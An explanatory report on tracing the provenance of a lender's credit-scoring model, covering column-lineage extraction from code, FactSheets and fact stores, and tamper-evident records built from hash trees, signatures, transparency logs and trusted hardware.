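For a job with 200 vertices, of which 6 were revoked and 4 failed, s is 0.95, and (6 + 4) / (1 − 0.95) gives 200. The model therefore has enough information to recover the dropped column, T, for every job with at least one revoked or failed vertex. For the other jobs, s is 1 whatever the total, so T cannot be recovered.

T belongs in C by the task's definition because a feature derives from it, but the tracking algorithm will add T to the exclusion set when it reaches `drop`. It may also add T to the inclusion set, since the ratio selects T by name from a table that Vamsa has labelled. Subtracting the exclusion set from the inclusion set, as in the heart-disease example, would then remove T from the answer, so nobody would warn the model's owners if T were corrupt.

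M7 has the same pattern. Suppose that its preparation script contains these lines:

```
rates = d3.groupby("postcode")["defaulted"].mean()
d3["area_default_rate"] = d3["postcode"].map(rates)
prepared = d3.drop(columns=["postcode", "national_id"])
```

The exclusion set would be {`postcode`, `national_id`}. The script does drop both columns, but only `national_id` has no influence on M7. "Excluded" therefore means only "removed by name at some point", and the lender should also search the graph for any new column that the script computed from an excluded one before dropping it. The lender needs that search to check compliance with a rule that bans a column from training.

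Column links inferred from code in SQL, the standard language for database queries, can omit columns that affect a result only by determining how rows are joined or grouped. *DataTrace* (2026) compared inferred links with the effect of actually changing each source column and rerunning the query. Across 13 projects, the inferred links had a precision of 100% and a recall of 94.4%, with 904 links found and 54 missed. These figures exclude another 225 cases in which a column affected only how rows were joined or grouped, all of which the column links left out by design. Including them would cut recall to 904 / 1,183, or about 76%.

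`postcode` is a grouping column of this kind. If the lender had calculated its averages in SQL, a tool with the same design might link them to `defaulted` but not to `postcode`.

### Code that reading cannot settle

Namaki and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it for every script. They set aside conditions and loops, citing earlier work that found few of them in data science scripts. A lender's production code may well have more. If the preparation script computed `area_default_rate` only when a settings file contained `use_location: true`, the script's text would be the same whether or not M7 used location.

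Ordinary calls can be ambiguous too, because their syntax does not show whether they change the data. Li and colleagues give the example of pandas tables, where `dropna(inplace=True)` changes the table itself, while `truncate` returns part of it and leaves the original alone. Two names can also refer to the same table, so a change made under one name silently affects the other.

Geyser, a later system from largely the same group at Microsoft, combines static provenance with dynamic provenance captured at run time, and still relies on a knowledge base (Psallidas, Leszczynski and colleagues, *Demonstration of Geyser*). The paper demonstrates Geyser on checking models for compliance, finding questionable code, tracking model versions and detecting poisoned data, which is data tampered with to corrupt a model. According to *APEX-DAG* (Eggers, Żukowska and Abedjan, 2025), Geyser gets more detailed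 lineage than Vamsa by inserting code into the user's pipeline and executing it.

Running the heart-disease script would resolve much of what its code leaves open. With the real file loaded, [3, ∞) becomes a list of names, and the misplaced `.values` causes an immediate error. But the lender needs the data and the right software versions to run a script, and a run follows only one branch of each condition. If a model's training data no longer exists, reading the code may be the only option.

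A compromise is to use run-time capture only for operations the knowledge base does not cover. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* proposes this for Vamsa and DPDS, the tool that records changes to pandas tables. Vamsa would handle the operations it recognises, and DPDS would infer the rest by comparing the tables before and after each operation. As of 2023, this was future work.

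### Replacing the knowledge base

A hand-written knowledge base goes out of date as new libraries appear. Eggers and colleagues give the example of Polars, a newer alternative to pandas. They say neither Vamsa nor Geyser could track it because it was missing from their knowledge bases. Their system, APEX-DAG, trains a neural network on about 100,000 data-flow graphs and then on a smaller set labelled with roles such as dataset and transformation. The network can recognise an unfamiliar function from how the surrounding code uses its result. For instance, Polars reads a file in much the same way as pandas does. The demonstration paper reports no accuracy figures, so there is little evidence yet that the network's guess is better than a missing entry in a compliance record.

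Another option, proposed in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025), is to ask a language model for the missing entries and validate its answers by other means. In the paper's early experiments, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly about provenance within single functions but could not trace it from one function to the next.

CRABS, a system by Li and colleagues, traces which variables pass between the cells of a notebook, the separate blocks of code in it. It analyzes the syntax to find a minimum set of links that must exist and a maximum set that could. It uses GPT-4o only to answer yes-or-no questions about the difference between the two sets. In tests on 50 popular Kaggle notebooks, GPT-4o answered 1,397 of 1,425 questions correctly. CRABS scored 98.57% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while GPT-4o working alone on whole notebooks scored 70.10%. Without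 CRABS, GPT-4o listed variables that did not exist and returned the wrong number of cells for ten long notebooks.

That is strong evidence for combining the two methods, but the code was fairly tidy. The researchers inspected 104 notebooks to find 50 that met their conditions, excluding any that passed data between cells through files. Only 37 of the 50 graphs were exactly right. CRABS also tracks whole variables, so it would link the prepared table to D3 but not `area_default_rate` to `postcode`.

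Column-level results on production code are weaker. In *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts label the origin of 1,700 output columns in 50 scripts used at Microsoft, written in SQL, Python and C#. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its source tables, transformation code and aggregation, but gave it 0 if the format was wrong or the source columns were not exactly right.

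| Model | Instructions only | With one example answer | With one worked explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.418 | 0.673 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.654 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.355 | 0.623 | 0.734 |

An answer with any wrong source column scores 0, so GPT-4.1's score of 0.767 means it named exactly the right columns at least 76.7% of the time, averaged over scripts. The true share could be higher, because a correct answer loses points when its code is worded differently from the expert's. Scores mostly fell as scripts became harder. The best results also needed an expert to write a worked explanation for each script, which reduces the saving. OpenAI has replaced both of its models several times since, so current ones would probably do better.

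### Rewriting the script

A language model can also rewrite a script so that ordinary software can track its data. *Messy Code Makes Managing ML Pipelines Difficult?* (Schelter and Grafberger, 2024) describes Lester, a prototype that does this with GPT-4. In the rewritten code, every statement that computes a new column also lists its source columns. Lester then tracks rows and columns as it runs the code.

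In one example, a company finds credit card numbers in the subject lines of customers' emails. A pipeline had copied `mail_subject` into a column called `title` and turned `title` into two sets of numerical features. With these links recorded, Lester could find the affected values, blank them out and adjust the model approximately in under a second. Rerunning the pipeline on 100,000 emails took more than 140 minutes.

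GPT-4's version of the data preparation needed no corrections, and its version of the feature code needed two small ones. Schelter and Grafberger consider full automation unrealistic, but people do badly at this work too. The two researchers gave nine specialists in machine learning or data engineering an hour to add a fairness measure to a pipeline and record which rows had trained the model. Four added the fairness measure, with minor errors, and only two completed both tasks.

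*Towards Regaining Control over Messy Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to extract a logical query plan, a description of the operations on the data, from messy code. *An LLM-guided platform for multi-granular collection and management of data provenance* (Gregori, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that has a language model rewrite the pipeline and store a description of each step. Abramyan and colleagues, who call this system PROLIT, report that users can choose among four levels of detail, from a rough sketch to links between individual cells.

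A rewritten script for M7 would be new code, and commit `4f2a9c1` would still be the code that trained the model. Beck could run both versions on D3 and compare the prepared tables. Matching tables would show that the rewrite computes the same values, but the list of source columns could still be wrong. If GPT-4 had listed only `defaulted` as the source of `area_default_rate`, the tables would still match, but the link to `postcode` would be missing.

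When the lender adds column links to M7's record in this way, it should mark them as inferred by software and record the commit, the extractor's name and version, and the version of the knowledge base or language model. If someone later adds a missing function to the knowledge base, the lender can rerun the extraction on commit `4f2a9c1` and keep the new links beside the old ones.

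## Collecting facts from people and tools in one store

Column links extracted from the preparation script would show that `area_default_rate` depends on `postcode`, but not why Beck chose an average. M7's purpose and risk rating are also missing from the logs, because people decide them in meetings and emails. Software can record that Adler approved M7, but she has to write down what she concluded from the test report.

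A fact store is a central database that holds entries like these alongside the facts that tools send automatically. The lender can use it to produce FactSheets, which are sets of facts gathered over the life of a model or service and presented for a particular reader.

### Supplier declarations

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, proposed the FactSheet, modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually on the basis of its own tests. A FactSheet would be a voluntary declaration about an AI service, which may combine several models. The supplier could answer "N/A" or "Proprietary" to any question.

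The proposal already included lineage. A supplier should be able to tell which version of the service was running on any past date, how often it had retrained the models, with what data and settings, and what prompted each retraining. The supplier could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and any change to the service would require a new version. Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in nearly the whole document eventually. They thought outside certification might follow, probably only for uses with the highest stakes.

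The proposal's examples were two fictitious services, so they did not show whether developers could answer its questions. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with real models. After interviewing six data scientists, the researchers asked nine developers in their own organisation to write FactSheets, using a sample with 39 questions. Six of the nine later answered a shorter list of ten questions in one-hour sessions with a researcher, and still found the work difficult and slow.

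Some developers had forgotten what they did. For one FactSheet, it took several hours over two days to find out how a data scientist had transformed the training data, even though the original table had only 25 columns and 1,000 rows and the data scientist was still available to help. Developers also struggled to guess what readers would need, and left out things that seemed obvious to them.

Most of the nine developers assumed that bias was not an issue for their model, even when further questions showed that it might be. Hind and colleagues say that developers who know about bias metrics may just state that the data contains no protected variables, without looking for features that correlate with them. Beck could truthfully write that D3 has no ethnicity column, although `area_default_rate` may be correlated with ethnicity. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are,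 but an M7 FactSheet could easily have all of them.

### Seven steps and many templates

The next change was to start with the reader. After writing FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, concluded that no single list of questions would suit everyone. They call such a list a template, and an organisation may need several. A small FactSheets team leads the work, which has seven steps:

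1. Interview readers. The team would ask Adler what decisions she makes, what she needs to know and how much data science she understands.
2. Interview the people who will supply the facts. Beck would explain what he did that nobody else knows about, and which facts a tool could record.
3. Write a template. The team groups the questions and decides whether a tool or a person will answer each one.
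4. Fill it in as a trial, looking for gaps and unfamiliar terms.
5. Have the actual suppliers of the facts fill it in. Beck would describe the training and Adler the validation.
6. Ask readers to imagine doing their work with the result, and to point out anything missing, unnecessary or confusing.
7. Repeat the process for other readers and purposes.

Richards and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises objects in photographs. A developer choosing a model from a catalogue gets a template with ten questions, on topics such as the model's inputs, its accuracy and the conditions in which it performs poorly. They also imagine a city using the same model to sort residents' photos of damaged property. The city's ethics board needs a different template, with questions about privacy and fairness. For example, if the model missed damage on crowded streets, the city might send more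 repair crews to richer areas.

*A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, a later version of the paper by Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, suggests also involving the people a model affects, such as applicants. This would be worthwhile for M7, since an applicant is more likely than Beck to ask whether an address counts against them.

### How a fact store works

Hind and colleagues also recommended an open programming interface through which any tool could register a model, post facts about it and retrieve them. They thought a single system for all work on models would restrict teams' choice of tools too much. In their design, policies could control which facts to collect and templates what each reader sees, while access tags could hide confidential facts.

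Two of M7's facts might look like this in such a store:

```
{"model": "credit/7", "fact": "max_depth", "value": 3,
 "source": "MLflow run R17", "time": "2026-02-10T14:02:52"}

{"model": "credit/7", "fact": "reason_for_area_average",
 "summary": "Too few applicants per postcode to use it directly.",
 "detail": "D3 has 800 postcodes with 50 applicants in each.",
 "source": "Jonas Beck", "time": "2026-02-11T09:15:00",
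 "commit": "4f2a9c1",
 "readers": ["data_scientist", "validator", "regulator"]}
```

Beck writes the reason once, and a template can print the summary alone or add the detail. Hind and colleagues suggested splitting facts into parts like this after finding that some readers needed the same fact at different levels of detail. The `commit` field links the reason to the code it explains.

IBM turned the research into a product. In December 2020, Dobrin (2020) presented its FactSheet tools as a complement to Cloud Pak for Data, IBM's data platform. The present product, AI Factsheets, belongs to a larger package called watsonx.governance. It is organised around use cases, which describe a business problem and are grouped in inventories. For M7, the process would go like this:

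1. The head of lending creates a use case. IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases* lists fields for a description, risk level, owner and supporting documents.
2. Once the use case has approval, its owner changes the status to "Awaiting development" and sends Beck a link, as IBM describes.
3. Beck trains M7 and attaches it to the use case under an "approach", meaning one way of solving the problem. According to IBM's *Tracking assets in an AI use case*, a use case can have several approaches, so a model without location data could be another.
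4. The product collects facts about the model and its training data. A Python library from IBM can also collect them from notebooks and from other companies' machine learning systems.
5. Evaluations add measurements of accuracy, fairness and drift, which is change in the data or the model's performance over time.
6. The status moves through validation and approval to "In operation", and finally to "Decommissioned".
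7. Users export a basic or full report as a PDF. Administrators can change which fields it contains.

Most of the fields that people fill in are optional, including the risk level. Users can also change the status by hand, so "AI asset approved" is as weak a form of evidence as a tag in MLflow's registry. The lender should therefore store Adler's approval as a separate fact.

According to one version of IBM's product documentation, a factsheet keeps only the latest activity in each category, so an evaluation in production overwrites an earlier one. This matters more for audit than the previous difference from the 2018 proposal. If M7's earlier results were overwritten, a reader could find Adler's approval beside test results she had never seen. A lender using the product should export a full report at every approval or keep all test results elsewhere.

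### M7 for three readers

Suppose the lender's store holds these facts about M7:

| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict default on consumer loans | Head of lending |
| Risk | High | Head of lending |
| Data | D3, 40,000 applications | Preparation log |
| Columns | `area_default_rate` comes from `postcode` and `defaulted` | Static extraction |
| Code | `4f2a9c1` | MLflow |
| Settings | `learning_rate` 0.1, `max_depth` 3 | MLflow |
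| Reason for average | Too few applicants per postcode | Beck |
| Test | Accuracy of 0.88 on D4 | MLflow |
| Origin of D4 | Missing | Nobody has entered it |
| Approval | 3 March 2026 | Adler |

Three templates could use them as follows:

| Reader | Question in the template | M7's entry | Facts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | How can I retrain the model? | Prepare D3 with commit `4f2a9c1`, then train with rate 0.1 and depth 3 | Data, code, settings |
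| Data scientist | Why is there no postcode column? | An average replaced it, because each postcode had too few applicants | Columns, reason |
| Validator | Does location affect the score? | It can, through `area_default_rate` | Columns |
| Validator | Is the test data independent? | Unknown, because the origin of D4 is missing | Test, origin of D4 |
| Regulator | What is the model for, and how risky is it? | Predicting default on consumer loans; high risk | Purpose, risk |
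| Regulator | Does location affect the score? | It can, through each area's past default rate | Columns |
| Regulator | Who approved it, and on what evidence? | Ruth Adler, on 3 March 2026, after a test on D4 of unknown origin | Approval, test, origin of D4 |

All three accounts of the postcode come from the same stored link, so if someone corrects the link, every new report will contain the correction. With this template, Adler would also have seen, before approving M7, that nobody had recorded where D4 came from.

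A template can also hide a problem without containing anything false. If the lender removed the origin of D4 from the regulator's template, the report would no longer show the gap. The lender should therefore keep old versions of its templates, and a regulator who doubts a report should ask for every fact in the store.

### Trials of the methodology

The main evidence comes from *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022). The researchers followed a healthcare AI organisation for three months while it wrote FactSheets for four models. The writers, none of whom had training in user-centred design, finished two of the four FactSheets in that time, one for tools that help investigate insurance fraud and one for a model of hospital patients' risk of death. The researchers held 17 interviews with six writers and ten readers.

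One writer documenting the fraud tools skipped the interviews with readers to save time, and the team then had to rewrite much of the FactSheet. The writers documenting the other models started from the finished template, which saved work even though the models were quite different.

Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheet to earlier documentation. Seven also said something was missing, and what they wanted depended on their jobs. A business analyst wanted to know what counts as a good score, while a regulatory specialist wanted known risks and the steps taken to reduce them. A researcher wanted the data sources and details of how the data was cleaned. A FactSheet can evidently satisfy most readers while leaving out much of the model's provenance.

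Writers reported spending between 6 and 24 hours each. Their estimates add up to 39 hours for the fraud tools, which had two writers, and 33 hours for the hospital model, which had three. These totals leave out the readers' time. In IBM's own early trials, Richards and colleagues found that about half the work went into collecting readers' comments and revising the text. The lender could expect M7's first FactSheet to take about a working week, and later versions much less if most of the facts stayed the same.

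Piorkowski and colleagues all work for IBM and helped design the methodology. They asked readers about completeness, clarity and layout, but did not check the entries against the models. The study is decent evidence that ordinary development teams can follow the seven steps and produce something their colleagues like, but much weaker evidence that the recorded facts are correct.

### How much software can collect

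Piorkowski and colleagues expect tools to take over more of the work, and the Vienna thesis by Dass gives some idea of how much. Its abstract reports that its system for combining metadata captured over 70% of the fields automatically or semi-automatically. In a semi-automatic field, the user might choose from a list or enter a number that the software then checks. The thesis's tables contain two different measures:

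| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All terms in five vocabularies that the system recorded | 150 of 269 | 55.76% |
| Terms relevant to the task that it recorded | 150 of 214 | 70.09% |
| Recorded fields captured automatically | 183 of 228 | 80.26% |
| Recorded fields captured semi-automatically | 15 of 228 | 6.58% |
| Recorded fields entered by hand | 30 of 228 | 13.16% |

The figure in the abstract seems to be the 70.09%, which measures coverage. Software helped capture about 87% of the recorded fields, but that percentage excludes anything the system failed to record. The split between automatic and manual capture is also unclear, because the thesis lists several reasons and intended uses under both.

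Counting fields gives the Python version the same weight as the reason for choosing a model. Users enter only about an eighth of the fields by hand, but the system cannot get these from logs. They include the model's intended use, its limitations, ethical considerations and the reasons for design choices. The system shows a form for these fields at the end of each run and stores a note such as "No justification provided" for any left blank. Dass found that users' answers varied in depth and detail.

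The user study had two participants, a data science student and an IT student. Both repeated an earlier run from the stored information, although one needed some help. This shows that the system can work, but a test with two people and a small practice dataset cannot show how it would perform in a company. The thesis also describes one of the repeated runs as logistic regression but lists settings, such as 100 estimators, that belong to a tree-based model like a random forest. Neither measure in the table would reveal this contradiction.

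### Stale entries, box-ticking and vendors

Facts that people type in go out of date more easily than logged ones. If Beck stopped using the postcode average in version 8, someone might still copy the outdated reason for using it into the new FactSheet. The store can detect this by comparing commits and marking the reason as unconfirmed until Beck reviews it. It cannot detect changes that leave no trace in the code, such as staff starting to use M7 to set credit limits, which would make the stated purpose wrong. A yearly review by the head of lending would help if they ask staff how they use the model.

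Long forms also encourage people to write whatever lets them finish. Hind and colleagues recommend showing examples of good answers and adding follow-up questions where people often choose "not applicable". When Beck enters "no protected variables", the form could list every feature derived from location and ask him about each.

Making every field compulsory is riskier, because a tired engineer can fill one with a meaningless sentence. Dass encouraged answers but did not require them, to avoid delaying experiments. That is sensible during development, since a reader can see a blank and ask about it. Before approval, the lender should be stricter and have Adler read the reasons herself.

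Dependence on one vendor is harder to avoid. IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*, which covers version 4.7.3, describes the product as a separate service that had once been part of Watson Knowledge Catalog. According to IBM's *AI Factsheets*, IBM has supported the product only within watsonx.governance since version 5.3.0, and customers who ran it separately have to migrate. The lender may have to keep M7's documentation for ten years, so it should expect at least one such change.

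IBM says the product can track models built with other companies' tools and that customers can add their own fields through a programming interface. The lender could keep using the PDF reports if it changed vendor, but software cannot easily search them for every model that used D3. Before buying any fact store, the lender should check that it can export each fact in a structured format with its source, time and links, and test the export by loading it into another database.

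If the lender built its own store, it would depend on the engineers who maintain the software instead of on the vendor. With only a few models, it could keep the facts as structured text files in Git, where old entries remain available after someone changes them. Beck could manage that easily, though Adler and the head of lending would probably need a simple form for their entries.

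## Making later changes to a record detectable

The administrator of the lender's fact store can change any entry, including its time. When Adler approved M7 on 3 March, the origin of D4 was missing from the store. Suppose a refused applicant complains in September, and the administrator fills the gap with "separate sample of applications" and backdates the entry to 1 March. An auditor who reads the store in October will think Adler knew where the test data came from. An access log might reveal the change, but the same person often administers that log.

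Several techniques let an outsider detect later changes to a record. They range from simple hashes to special hardware, and the stronger ones generally take more resources to run.

### Hashes and hash trees

The simplest technique is to store a hash of each artifact and later compare it with a newly computed one. This detects file corruption or a colleague accidentally overwriting `applications.csv`, but not changes by an administrator, who can replace both the file and its hash.

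A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces a whole history to one short value that the lender can give to an outsider. Software hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one value, the root, is left. The listing shows a tree for M7 on the day of the approval, and again after someone changes one applicant's `defaulted` value in D3 from 1 to 0. The four-character hashes are made up; real ones from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

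```
                                3 March   September
A     D3                        3e91      c07a   changed
B     code at 4f2a9c1           77b2      77b2
C     D3_features               0d5f      0d5f
D     log of R17                b84c      b84c
E     M7                        e61a      e61a
F     D4                        29f3      29f3
G     test report               5ac8      5ac8
H     facts and approval        f410      f410

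AB    hash of A and B           912d      06be   changed
CD    hash of C and D           4c7e      4c7e
EF    hash of E and F           d3a5      d3a5
GH    hash of G and H           8b16      8b16
ABCD  hash of AB and CD         60f9      e2d7   changed
EFGH  hash of EF and GH         17c3      17c3
root  hash of ABCD and EFGH     a5e8      3b40   changed
```

Four of the 15 values change. If the lender gave its auditor the root `a5e8` in March, she can recompute the tree from the lender's files in September, get `3b40`, and know that something has changed. She then asks for the eight hashes that the lender stored in March. If they still combine to `a5e8`, they are the originals, and comparing them with the new ones leads her to D3. The false entry about D4 would also have changed four values: H, GH, EFGH and the root.

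She cannot tell which row of D3 changed, because A covers the whole file. But she can get evidence of when it changed by running the preparation script on the altered file. One fewer default lowers `area_default_rate` by 0.02 for all 50 applicants in that postcode, so the resulting table will not match C, which suggests that someone changed D3 after the preparation step.

The lender could also build a hash tree over D3's 40,000 rows and use its root as A. If the lender kept the row hashes, the auditor could follow the mismatches down 16 levels to the altered row.

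A tree also lets an auditor check one item without the others. To show that the test report belongs to the March tree, the lender supplies the report and three hashes: H, EF and ABCD. The auditor hashes the report and combines the result with these to get the root. The three hashes are the report's path. In a tree of a million items, a path has only 20 hashes.

### Signatures and attestations

If only the lender's server holds the March root, the administrator can compute a new tree and delete the old one. A digital signature makes this harder. Adler signs the root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The administrator cannot sign a new root as Adler unless the server also holds her private key.

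A signature does not prove when she signed. Adler herself could sign a different root in September and enter 3 March as the date.

An attestation is a signed statement about one step, with its inputs and outputs. in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains, calls such a statement a link. A simplified link for M7's preparation step might look like this:

```
{"name": "prepare",
 "materials": {"applications.csv": "3e91", "code_4f2a9c1": "77b2"},
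 "products":  {"features.csv": "0d5f"},
 "signature": "..."}
```

The link for R17 should list `0d5f` among its materials. If it lists another value, R17 did not use the table that the preparation step produced. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that in-toto also lets the owner of a pipeline specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. The lender could require Beck's key for training and Adler's for approval, and software would then reject an approval that Beck signed.

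### Transparency logs and trusted hardware

A transparency log makes backdating detectable. It accepts new entries, but nobody can remove an old one unnoticed. Rekor, the Sigstore project's log, keeps its entries in a hash tree and appends each new one. Someone who saved Monday's root can check that Tuesday's tree still contains everything from Monday. If Adler's signed root entered the log on 3 March, a replacement she signed in September would appear after it.

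The log's operator could still show different trees to different people, so outsiders need to save roots and compare them. A single lender can get much of the benefit by sending its root to an outside auditor every night, which costs almost nothing.

The training server could sign a link that lists `D3_features` for R17 while training M7 on another table, and a log would not reveal the substitution. Hardware attestation addresses this. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter. The processor signs a hash of the program together with a value that the program supplies, such as a hash of its results. The manufacturer certifies the signing key. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer and has read the program can tell which code produced the results.

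### AIBoMGen

Another way to protect the training step is to have a third party run it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, present a prototype platform that trains models for its users and produces a signed AIBOM for every job. It works like this:

1. The engineer uploads a dataset, a model and training settings through a restricted interface, which does not accept training scripts.
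2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings, software environment, metrics and logs.
3. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each input and output and lists them in a signed in-toto link.
4. It generates an AIBOM that refers to the link, and signs that as well.
5. It uploads the results to storage that only the platform can write to.

A verifier can submit the AIBOM to check both its signature and its underlying link, or check the link alone. The platform can also compare a single file with its recorded hash, or recheck every stored file that a link lists.

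Generating the AIBOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was 3.0% of the training time for a 13-second job and 0.17% for a 231-second job. For R17, which took 42 seconds, it would be about 1%. The tests varied only the number of epochs, so they do not show how long the platform would take to hash a very large dataset.

According to the paper's abstract, AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. However, the paper's threat evaluation consists mostly of analysing possible attacks and defences, and includes no count of attempted attacks and no detection rate.

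| Attack | Main defences | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or malformed uploads | Format checks, safe model loading, isolated containers | Valid data that is biased or poisoned |
| Interference with training | Fixed workflow, read-only containers, compulsory AIBOM | A container escape or a flaw in the interface |
| Changes to finished files | Hashes, signatures, restricted storage | Forgery with a stolen platform key |
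| Unauthorised access | Login through Microsoft's Azure service | A stolen login, since the platform has no alerts for suspicious activity |

The claim is credible for finished files, because each has a signed hash. The other defences are sensible, but the paper offers little evidence of how well they withstand an attack. It excludes unknown flaws in the platform from its scope.

The design depends on the platform's operator, who holds the single key that signs every record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, and that each organisation could later have its own key in a hardware security module, a device that protects keys. If the lender ran the platform itself, its administrator might control the key, and the signatures would not help the auditor detect changes.

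AIBoMGen would also be a poor fit for M7. It supports only TensorFlow, while Beck used scikit-learn, and it would not run his preparation script. Even if he rewrote the training in TensorFlow, he would have to upload the prepared table, so the signed history would begin after `postcode` was gone.

### Covering more of the history

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate objects for datasets, training code, weights, settings and the deployed system, each with its own hash and signature. Links between these objects would let the lender trace M7 back to D3, or find every model it had trained with a vulnerable software library.

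The paper reports no timings, and very large datasets are a problem for the design. For these, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of only some blocks of data, which gives much weaker protection against small changes. If the lender hashed a random 1% of D3's rows, a change to one row would escape detection 99 times in 100. The design also has no procedure yet for withdrawing attestations when a signed dataset turns out to be compromised.

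Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, combines attestations with a log and trusted hardware. A program running beside the training pipeline hashes the inputs and outputs and records each transformation. Each new attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain backwards. Atlas stores the attestations in an extended version of Rekor and uses Intel's TDX to protect the pipeline while it runs.

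Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests on two language models, but Spoczynski and colleagues give no detailed timings. They assume that the log's operator and the verifiers are honest and that the hardware has no known flaws. They exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. They note that support for attesting GPUs, which do most large-scale training, is still limited.

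*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) provides better measurements of the overhead of hardware attestation. Its system runs a measuring program inside Intel's SGX, another trusted execution environment. The system can attest that a model came from particular data and settings, reached a certain accuracy, or produced a particular prediction.

| Task | Time without attestation | Added time | Increase |
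|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model on census data | 10.95 s | 35 ms | 0.32% |
| Training a small model on photographs of faces | 311 min | 1.18 s | 0.01% |
| One prediction by the census model | 0.75 ms | 29.67 ms | 3,955% |
| One prediction by the face model | 229 ms | 91 ms | 40% |

Census data is a table much like D3, so attesting R17 would probably take very little time. Attesting every applicant's score separately would be relatively slow, although 30 milliseconds hardly matters for a loan decision. A faster option is to attest a signing key once and use it for later predictions. The times in the paper's table show that this option increases the time by 117% and 30% for the two models. The same table lists the increases as 1.17% and 0.30% because it labels ratios as percentages.

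The percentages also leave out the overhead of the protected environment itself, because the baseline already ran inside it. The face model took more than five hours to train on 11,852 small images using an ordinary processor. A lender that had to move a large neural network from GPUs to such a system would be much more concerned about the longer training time than about 1.18 seconds.

### Distributed ledgers

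A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, keeps copies of a log with several organisations so that none of them can rewrite it alone. Nirujan and colleagues describe HvCoSS, which builds a hash structure over data, preprocessing scripts, settings and model weights and records the root hash on a ledger. GovernAI uses an append-only ledger to record how models descend from and branch off one another. Such systems make most sense when organisations that do not trust one another share a model, since one lender and one auditor can exchange root hashes without a ledger.

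A ledger can also help a verifier check whether training took place at all. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer post a plan to a ledger before training, then save checkpoints of the model and post one Merkle root for each epoch's checkpoints. A verifier chooses short segments at random, checks their data against the root and repeats those steps. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

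1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a fifth of the segments are fabricated, 10 checks would catch the fraud at least 89% of the time, and 20 checks about 99%. This assumes that the trainer cannot predict which segments the verifier will choose. SciCheck also compares training statistics with those from the verifier's own run. Fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, so catching them required repeating segments. A plausible log of losses and gradients is therefore poor evidence that anyone trained a model.

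In tests on three kinds of small neural network, SciCheck had F1 scores between 0.906 and 0.976 and rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mainly because of the verifier's own run. For M7, repeating all 42 seconds of R17 would be simpler for the auditor, if the lender had recorded the random seed and software versions.

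### Valid signatures on false statements

Beck could mistakenly sign a statement that D4 shares no rows with D3. The signature would be valid and the root would match, so an auditor who checked only those would accept the error every year. Tamper protection begins only when someone first hashes or signs an item. Anything already false at that point stays in the record, and a run that Beck never logged will not be in the tree.

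A matching hash for D3 shows that the file is the same as in March, but not that the lender obtained the 40,000 applications lawfully, was allowed to train a model on them, or labelled the defaults correctly. TAIBOM's comparison with other tools lists "data poisoning detection" as a strength, but hashes can reveal only poisoning after someone has recorded a clean version. Safronov and colleagues themselves warn that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

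Hardware attestation has a similar limit. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a technique that restricts what a model can reveal about any one person. Attestation can confirm that a differential privacy program ran, but not that the program implements the technique correctly.

### Erasing data from a permanent record

Permanent ledgers conflict with the right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued draft guidance on this in 2025. In its announcement, reproduced in EFDPO's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data through blockchains*, the EDPB advised, as a general rule, against storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), dates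 from 7 July 2026. The headline of PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) suggests that the final version keeps this rule.

The usual solution is to put only hashes and signatures on the ledger and keep the data elsewhere. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest this for Atlas, mainly to save storage and speed up queries. But a hash of a short personal detail can reveal it. If national identity numbers have ten digits, there are ten billion possibilities, and a computer testing a billion a second will find the right one within ten seconds. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, to each row before hashing it. It keeps the salt with the row and deletes both when it has to erase the applicant's data.

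Erasure also changes the hash of D3, so it can look like tampering. A hash tree over the rows mostly solves this. The lender deletes the applicant's row and salt but keeps the row's old hash, and the auditor can still check the other 39,999 rows against the March root. The lender should also sign an entry giving the date and reason for the deletion, without the applicant's name.

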